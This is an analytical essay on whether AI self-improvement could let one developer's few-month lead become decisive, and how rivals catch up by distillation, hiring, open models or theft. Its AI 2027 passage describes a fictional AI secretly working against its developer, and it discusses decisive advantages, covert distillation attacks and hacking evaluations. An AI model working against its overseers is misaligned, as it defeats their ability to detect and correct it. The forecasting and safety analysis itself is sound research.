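|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |

Research speed is the same in both cases for the first three and three quarter years. Over the next three months, it doubles infinitely many times without the minimum doubling time, but only once with it. Even with the minimum, research is 512 times as fast after five years as at the start, and a follower three months behind stays one doubling behind.

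Ord expects something like the second case. The generation time would fall as AI replaces the slower human steps, and growth would speed up until it settled at a fast exponential rate. Growth would eventually level off as the technology ran out of room to improve. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model never changes. A better method for the main training takes months to produce gains, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades.

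Eth and Davidson think training could get much shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system with ten times as much effective computing power. It would have good reason to do so in a fast race, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Ord's theorem is compatible with this, since it rules out an infinite explosion but allows a very fast one. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

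Ord's argument also makes acceleration harder to diagnose. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economists' models would imply that it will reach infinity in a finite time, but the same figures also fit a curve that never does. Some measures could go to infinity without AI becoming unboundedly intelligent. For example, a model that never made a mistake on routine computer work could finish tasks of any length, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly. He recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report their generation times.

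### Experiments need chips

Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, so even a developer with a million AI researchers would have to wait for results. Running more copies of an AI adds researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If progress requires both researchers and experiments, adding researchers alone soon stops speeding it up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's DeepMind from various years between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which developers increase computing power per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. Researchers and computing power are substitutes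 if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In their formula, if σ is 0.5 and both inputs carry equal weight, an unlimited number of researchers only doubles the research done on a fixed set of chips.

They ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite results. The first used researchers and raw computing power as the inputs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and developers shifted towards it so strongly that the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The second replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the developer's largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to pay, because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, yet developers devoted a larger share of their spending to them. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate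 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results imply different conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

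The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every developer always used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that 90% of its development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about the most important input.

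More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which is one of Forethought's reasons for doubting that a limited supply of chips would stop progress. This does not help if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because a developer will use the same efficiency gain to train a larger model. Learning more from small tests is more promising. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find mistakes before a test starts and stop the test as soon as the result is clear. How much these methods help probably depends on the kind of improvement, since testing a better way of prompting a model takes few chips, while the benefits of a new architecture may appear only at full size.

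### What developers and outsiders measured in 2026

The models describe what might happen after full automation, but developers have begun to report how much of their research AI does now. By Anthropic's own count, which Chan and colleagues cite, Claude led 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August. That share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If the tasks Claude leads had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, the whole workload would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher.

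Direct estimates of the speed-up come mostly from asking people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers, who said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of roughly four times. Anthropic also counted eight times as many lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that does not mean eight times as much research. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI, and the highest figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool being assessed.

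Performance on research tasks is just as uneven. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop standards can be lower than those of the main programme. Models now often beat people given eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do much worse at finding the cause of a complicated fault. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

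Epoch's index has kept rising at about the same rate since 2024, even though developers now rely on AI far more. The extra help may have made up for new ideas becoming harder to find, but the steady rate counts against the claim that research already runs several times as fast from start to finish.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combined the available numbers to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown about threefold a year, so they set r at 1. They estimate from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. With these values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive,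 which means that each doubling of software efficiency must roughly double research effort. They put the actual figure at about 9% a point since coding agents arrived, based on the speed-ups that engineers report. At that rate, doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5.

Chan and colleagues base their judgement that AI is not yet at the threshold on this rough calculation, and small changes reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If only that value is changed, r is about 2.1, the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point, and AI is already past it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than 1 and the threshold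 is higher. The 9% would also shrink if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues are more confident that AI is moving towards the threshold, because the benefit from each extra point seems to have been increasing.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further gains would depend on people improving the other stage. AI could also become very good at optimising its own training without improving as much at work whose results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where a computer can verify an improvement quickly, such as running a model more cheaply, and smaller gains in designing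 new architectures.

Better data could narrow the range considerably. Developers know how they divide research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI, but they have published almost nothing about how much goes to running AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This experiment would also address Whitfill and Wu's problem. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

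## Does a head start of a few months grow into a larger gap?

A research speed-up changes the race only if one developer gets a larger one than the other, or gets it sooner. In the simplest case, the follower is on the same path as the leader, a few months behind.

### From months to capability

Let A(t) be the leader's capability at time t, such as how much research its software gets out of a given set of chips, and let L be the time lead in years. The follower's capability is A(t − L), which is where the leader was L years ago. The gap is whatever the leader has gained since then:

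ln(leader's capability ÷ follower's capability) = g × L

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the yearly growth of ln A, averaged over the last L years. If L stays the same, the ratio grows only while g is rising, that is, while growth is accelerating. Exponential growth keeps g constant, so the ratio stays constant too, even if the growth is very fast.

Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months, roughly today's pace, and that the follower is three months behind. Three months is half a doubling, so the leader's software is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's. If both developers progress four times as fast, three months contain two doublings, and the leader's software is 4 times as efficient. At ten times the pace, three months contain five doublings, and it is 32 times as efficient. If the leader's pace quadrupled overnight, its advantage would grow from 1.4 times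 to 4 times over the next three months and then stop growing, because by then the follower's pace would have quadrupled too.

Growth could also keep accelerating. In the standard model of research, the most explosive case is growth proportional to the square of capability, which requires that extra researchers never get in each other's way and that ideas never get harder to find. Capability then goes to infinity on a definite date. If the leader is T months from that date and a follower is three months behind, their capabilities are proportional to 1/T and 1/(T + 3), so the ratio between them is 1 + 3/T.

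| Time until the leader's curve goes vertical | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 1 week | 14 |

A year before the date, the leader's advantage is smaller than it was under steady doubling. Most of the widening happens in the last few weeks, so a narrow gap today is weak evidence that it will stay narrow. The last rows are the least realistic, because growth would probably settle at a steady exponential rate once generations couldn't get any shorter, and the ratio would then stop growing.

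Whether the gap seems to grow also depends on the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating, the number that ranks chess players, is the logarithm of a player's strength. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In the same way, a leader whose AI stays four times as capable as its rival's is a fixed number of points ahead on a logarithmic scale, while the absolute difference keeps growing as both improve. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a three-month lead equals just under four points, and will still do so next year if the trend holds.

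A three-month lead also covers more generations of AI when generations are shorter. If each generation takes six months, the leader is half a generation ahead, and half the time both developers do their research with the same generation of AI. If each takes one month, the leader is three generations ahead and always works with AI that the follower doesn't have. Ord warns that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all race more likely by widening the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind.

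### If the follower learns from the leader

So far the follower has had to make every discovery itself. Suppose instead that the leader's research has become much faster than the follower's, but that spillovers wear the gap down. A simple assumption is that they remove a fixed share of it each year, because a larger gap leaves more to copy:

yearly change in log gap = (leader's growth − follower's own growth) − k × log gap

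The log gap is the logarithm of the capability ratio, and k is the rate at which spillovers erode the log gap. The gap stops changing when spillovers erode it as fast as the difference in growth rates widens it, which happens when the log gap equals that difference divided by k.

Suppose the follower's software doubles in efficiency every six months, a log growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and the leader's improves four times as fast, at 5.6 a year. If spillovers shrink the log gap at a yearly rate of k times its size, the gap settles at the difference between the two growth rates, 4.2, divided by k. If k is 4, spillovers alone would halve the log gap in about two months. The gap then settles at 1.05, which makes the leader's software about three times as efficient as the follower's. If k is 1, halving takes about eight months and the gap settles at 4.2, which makes the leader's software about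 67 times as efficient.

Despite the ratio of 67, the leader improves so quickly that it passed the follower's current level only nine months ago. With k at 4, the follower is a little over two months behind. If the leader speeds up further, the capability gap can grow without limit, but spillovers keep the time lead from exceeding 1/k years. The lead therefore approaches a year when k is 1 and three months when k is 4.

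The effect of faster research on the leader's advantage depends on whether copying gets faster too. Suppose both developers' growth rates triple. If the copying rate k also triples, the leader's advantage stays at about three. If k stays at 4, the advantage rises to about 23. The gap can therefore grow even if rivals copy as quickly as they do now, provided the leader makes discoveries faster. The model probably overstates how much followers that lack chips or skilled staff gain from copying, since they may not be able to use everything they copy. Evidence is needed to establish how fast copying is in practice.

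### If the leader runs out of room

The leader's growth could also slow because its AI is approaching a ceiling. Suppose both developers follow the same S-shaped curve, three months apart, and their software doubles every six weeks when it is far below the ceiling. The leader's advantage is about fourfold at first, but it starts to shrink well before the leader reaches the ceiling.

| Time | Leader, share of ceiling | Follower, share of ceiling | Ratio |
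|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is halfway | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 months later | 80% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 6 months later | 94% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 9 months later | 98% | 94% | 1.05 |

The follower never works faster than the leader did at the same stage, and it is still three months behind at the end. But once the leader has little left to gain, being three months ahead gives it almost no advantage.

Several things might set such a ceiling. According to Ord, even the best possible neural network could fall far short of what another design would achieve with the same computing power, and even the best silicon chip could be far below the physical limits. Training data could also be missing on some subjects, especially for knowledge that people don't put into words. Growth might even stall early because of limitations in the AI that started the process. In that case, two developers with different starting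 systems could end up at different levels, with the follower either below or above the leader. A leader might also use its advantage to find a better design with a higher ceiling before the follower reached the old one.

### Could a few months be decisive?

A ratio of 4 or 32 in software efficiency doesn't measure what the leader could do with it. In 2019, Kokotajlo used history to argue that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He estimated that, since the Industrial Revolution, a country would have needed a lead of about 30 years over everyone else to conquer the world. He also borrowed Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, the 30-year lead shrinks to between 0.3 years (less than four months) and 3 years.

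Kokotajlo supported the figure of 30 years by comparing armed forces from different times. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He thought that fighter planes facing planes 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He also imagined all of 1939 Germany travelling back to 1910, and guessed that it would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the rest of the world combined, a gap that in chess means winning about 90% of the time.

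A commenter objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because Germany in 1939 relied on trade with its neighbours, lacked the reserves of fuel and munitions to conquer western Europe, and could not have got enough fuel or good steel from the industry of 1910. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized western Europe's industry before its own economy collapsed, or reorganised within a year or two, but later allowed that the commenter might be right. The commenter also pointed to Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons in 2001 came from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the American invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed, though neither was sure what this implied for AI.

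The objection about supplies seems to apply here too. An AI developer years ahead in software would still need chips, electricity and factories from an economy that hadn't sped up nearly as much, so 30 years of general technological progress is a poor guide to 30 years' worth of progress in software alone.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when no country managed it during the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the plans out. He thought an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy. He also expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common as research got 10 to 100 times as fast, because they depend on people and institutions that would stay much the same. In the equation for spillovers, this means growth rates rise while k stays about the same.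 He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors were already willing to cover large losses. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

In his sketch of the race, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast to reach his threshold of 30 years.

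Rivals could respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a single project that could gain a decisive advantage, since only a few people would control it.

### The mistake about time

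Kokotajlo withdrew his argument because he had mistaken a growing lead in secret ideas for a growing lead in time. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* returns to the two cars accelerating onto a motorway and adds a strong wind, representing public discoveries, that pushes both. If the wind provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

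Using the earlier numbers, suppose the leader is half a doubling ahead, which is three months at today's pace, when progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast on the same day. The leader's software is still 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's, but the follower now needs only about ten days to reach that level. Over the next year the leader's software doubles 20 times. Eighteen of those doublings come from public discoveries, which the follower also gets, and two come from secret work. At the end of the year the leader is 2.5 doublings ahead, so its software is 5.7 times as efficient, but the follower is less than two months behind.

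This result differs so much from the first calculation because the speed-up comes from a different source. If each developer has to build its own AI to speed up its research, the follower speeds up three months after the leader, and the time lead holds. If both can use public ideas or buy the same AI from a third company, they speed up at the same time, and the time lead shrinks.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He made an exception for a takeoff in which research is concentrated. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and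 activism, with AI's help, without having to defeat it in a war.

Kokotajlo's retraction may go too far. When a commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, he answered that it might, and that his model was crude. In the example above, the time lead fell by almost half over the year while the leader's advantage in efficiency quadrupled. If winning a conflict depends on how much better the leader's AI is when it happens, a shorter time lead does little to help the follower.

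### *AI 2027* as a worked example

Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that puts dates and figures on such a race. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The other American developers are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

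The research speed-up is how much faster algorithms progress when researchers use AI. With a speed-up of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research speed-up | OpenBrain's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Helps with coding |
| January 2027 | 3 | Almost matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Does all the coding |
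| June 2027 | 10 | Does most of the research |
| August 2027 | 25 | Dominates the research |
| September 2027 | 50 | Is better at AI research than any human |

These speed-ups apply only to algorithmic progress, which made up about half of overall AI progress before AI took over the research. The other half came from using more computing power, and the supply of chips keeps growing at its normal rate, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast. Limited computing power also slows the research itself, because experiments have to wait for it. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its AI, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but together they make algorithmic progress no more than 50 times as fast.

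DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain by stealing from it. In February 2027 Chinese spies take the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and one spy keeps passing research secrets to Beijing for months. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with the same tenfold research speed-up OpenBrain had in June.

DeepCent's time lag has therefore fallen from six months to two, but the capability gap has grown. At a speed-up of 1.5 or less, a six-month lag amounts to at most nine months of algorithmic research at the old human pace. At a speed-up of between 10 and 25, a two-month lag amounts to 20 to 50 months. The American rivals, without stolen weights, do worse. In July 2027 they release AI that comes close to what OpenBrain had in January, and on the scenario's figures OpenBrain has done more than two years' worth of research in between.

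The time lead still matters when OpenBrain decides whether to pause. In September, its safety researchers find signs that its newest AI is working against the company, and they want to shelve it until they understand why. Other staff object that DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent carried on, a two-month pause would use up that lead, however large the capability gap had become.

The paper also considers a case in which the improvements eventually run out. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year, and human researchers could keep this up for another five to ten years before running out of improvements. AI that made research 100 times as fast would find all those improvements in 18 to 37 days. A follower three months behind would still be waiting for its own speed-up when the leader finished. For about two months, the leader could train such a model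 for between 1/32 and 1/1,000 of the follower's cost. The follower would then make the same improvements within a few weeks, and the advantage would disappear. A lead can therefore be enormous but short, so it matters what the leader could do in those two months.

### How the scenario has held up

Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat these dates as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The team never offered them as its middle estimate, and Alexander and several co-authors expected an intelligence explosion to happen later.

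AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The research speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters now thought AI had been helping less at the start of 2025 than they had first assumed. They also found the race closer than they had predicted, with zero to two months between the top American companies instead of three to nine. One of them has still defended the idea of a single front-runner, arguing that a race this close is unusual and that some company will probably be a couple of months ahead again in a few years.

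Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly by August. In November they changed their minds about how fast AI was progressing. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

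Outsiders can't check much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors speed up their research. METR's estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests, which the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues overstate AI's abilities. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, in which the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters were right to shorten their estimates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

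A faster pace doesn't restore the scenario's wide lead if both companies speed up. If software efficiency used to double every six months, a two-month lead made the leader's software about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. At twice that pace, the same lead makes it about 1.6 times as efficient. But METR studied only Anthropic. If a rival were still improving at the old pace, Anthropic's efficiency advantage over it would grow fourfold in a year, not counting any gains the rival made by copying.

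## Can followers catch up by copying the leader?

A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its model's answers, build on models that others give away, or steal the leader's model. Some of these routes take days and others take years, and what the follower gains also varies.

### Ideas and staff

The knowledge that something works is often the most useful thing a follower can copy. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source recalls that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a better bet.

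In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI published little about how it had trained the model, but DeepSeek had a capable reasoning model, R1, four months later. By contrast, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model sooner than many American companies did.

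Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, summarises Bostrom's argument that even a rival who watches the leader closely needs time to switch to the better approach. Wu adds that switching could require new equipment and a new architecture, and might take as long as starting from scratch. Switching seems less of an obstacle now, because the leading developers all train similar neural networks on similar chips.

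Leaders also copy followers. DeepSeek published a technique called multi-head latent attention, which makes models cheaper to run, and any American developer can use it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. So when a follower publishes its best work, the leader gets part of the benefit.

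Staff who move to another company take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 it had a model that clearly improved on GPT-4. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025, after its own models had fallen behind. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, less than three points below the best model at the time. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff don't account for all of its progress. Hiring is slower than borrowing a published idea, but Anthropic's history suggests it can turn a newcomer into a leader.

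### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation lets a follower train its model on examples of what the leader's model can do. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small distillation project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Their paper appeared in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

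Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes much larger efforts. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers, which provides the reward signal for training a model by trial and error. Others had Claude write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer.

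Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new model almost as soon as it comes out. Most of the remaining delay comes from training and testing the follower's own model.

Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025 and again in a February 2026 memo to Congress, where it complained of "ongoing efforts to free-ride", according to TechInformed. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, but Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* notes that it did not say who was responsible. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well (Osmonbekov 2026, in Fortune). In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said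 had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported.

MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusations in February. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry called the September claims groundless and distillation a normal practice that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but it objects to the fake accounts and to rivals using Claude in breach of its terms of service. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and the company cites them to support export controls on chips, which it already favoured.

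Even 16 million exchanges are a small amount of training data. At 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 32 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. Distillation therefore can't replace a model's main training, but it does provide worked examples of skills that the follower's model doesn't yet have, which are scarcer than ordinary training text.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's figures are consistent with their view, at least for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. However, DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

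Copying also seems to work better for some skills than for others. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser, measuring how far it got in turning each flaw into an attack. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models, which averaged about 76%, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. American developers restrict help with such attacks, so a copier would have few good examples to learn from.

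Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with the White House. AI Under Heaven cites another reason from Chinese media, which paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking hard.

Zhang's point holds for a developer that only copies, because it has nothing left to copy once it matches the leader's latest model. But a follower can also use the money it saved by copying to do its own research. Whitfill's example of a follower that uses GPT-8 to build GPT-9 depends on such research, since someone still has to work out how to build GPT-9.

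### How far behind are open models?

With enough chips, even a newcomer can start from the best open model. According to Epoch AI, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026.

To calculate this, Epoch takes the best open model available on each day and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous to the open model. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months.

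Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). It was eight or five months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each group of models and measure the distance between the trends, though this can hide a sudden change.

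The gap in capability averaged 8 points. The record has been rising by about 15 points a year, so that is a little over six months of progress, which fits the stricter estimate better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The lag may have grown slightly since then, but the change is smaller than the difference between Epoch's two tests.

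Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag could be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on Epoch's own test of visual reasoning, which uses photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. Chinese models, open or closed, have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

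In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open models trail closed ones at computer hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The long attack cost about $85 to run with the closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

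This narrowing does not yet include the latest advances. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 matched neither. In May Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, which Lambert thought had reduced the overall lag to perhaps three to five months. But Amodei's estimate was only about hacking, and K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws are consistent with it. A follower can be close behind in general ability and still far behind in hacking, the skill that matters most in a conflict.

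### Why catching up costs less than leading

The first developer to reach a given level of ability usually uses the most computation to get there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch estimates that Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10^25 calculations to train it. Three months later, DeepSeek released a new version of R1 that scored 142.2 and took an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 calculations to train, about an eighth as many.

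A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated that once some model has an ability, the computing power needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues, and Epoch, estimate that efficiency at the frontier improves by a factor of only about three to six a year. By the first estimate, a follower that waits six months would need between an eighth and a quarter of the leader's computing power, compared with 40% to 60% at the frontier rate.

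The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Frontier efficiency measures how much methods improve for developers breaking new ground. Catch-up efficiency compares the first model to reach a fixed score with the later model that reaches it using the least compute. The later developer can use distilled answers and better data, and it knows which methods worked. It can also train a smaller model that is good mainly at what the benchmarks test.

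Some of the saving may not come from progress. Costs fell eightfold in the three months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. At that rate, they would fall about 4,000-fold in a year, far more than any of these estimates. DeepSeek probably already used computing power more sparingly than Anthropic in February, so the comparison includes that difference as well as whatever developers learned over those three months.

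Catching up cheaply doesn't put a follower in the lead. A developer that has matched last year's best model for an eighth of the cost still has to pay as much as a leader would to develop any ability that nobody has demonstrated yet.

The leader's newest methods may also be less useful to a follower with fewer chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains, such as the transformer's, appear only at large scale. Suppose a method cuts the computing power needed for a model of the leader's size to a tenth, but only halves it for a model a hundred times smaller. A follower with only enough chips for the smaller model would get a twofold gain where the leader gets a tenfold one, even if it knew everything about the method. Such a follower might match older abilities cheaply but still be unable to make good use of the leader's latest ideas.

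### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower much more than distilling the model, though Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, told Mint that through distillation China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". Stolen weights are the original model, with all its abilities, whereas a distilled model imitates the original on the kinds of question someone thought to ask. A thief could also take the weights of an unreleased model, which nobody outside the company can distil.

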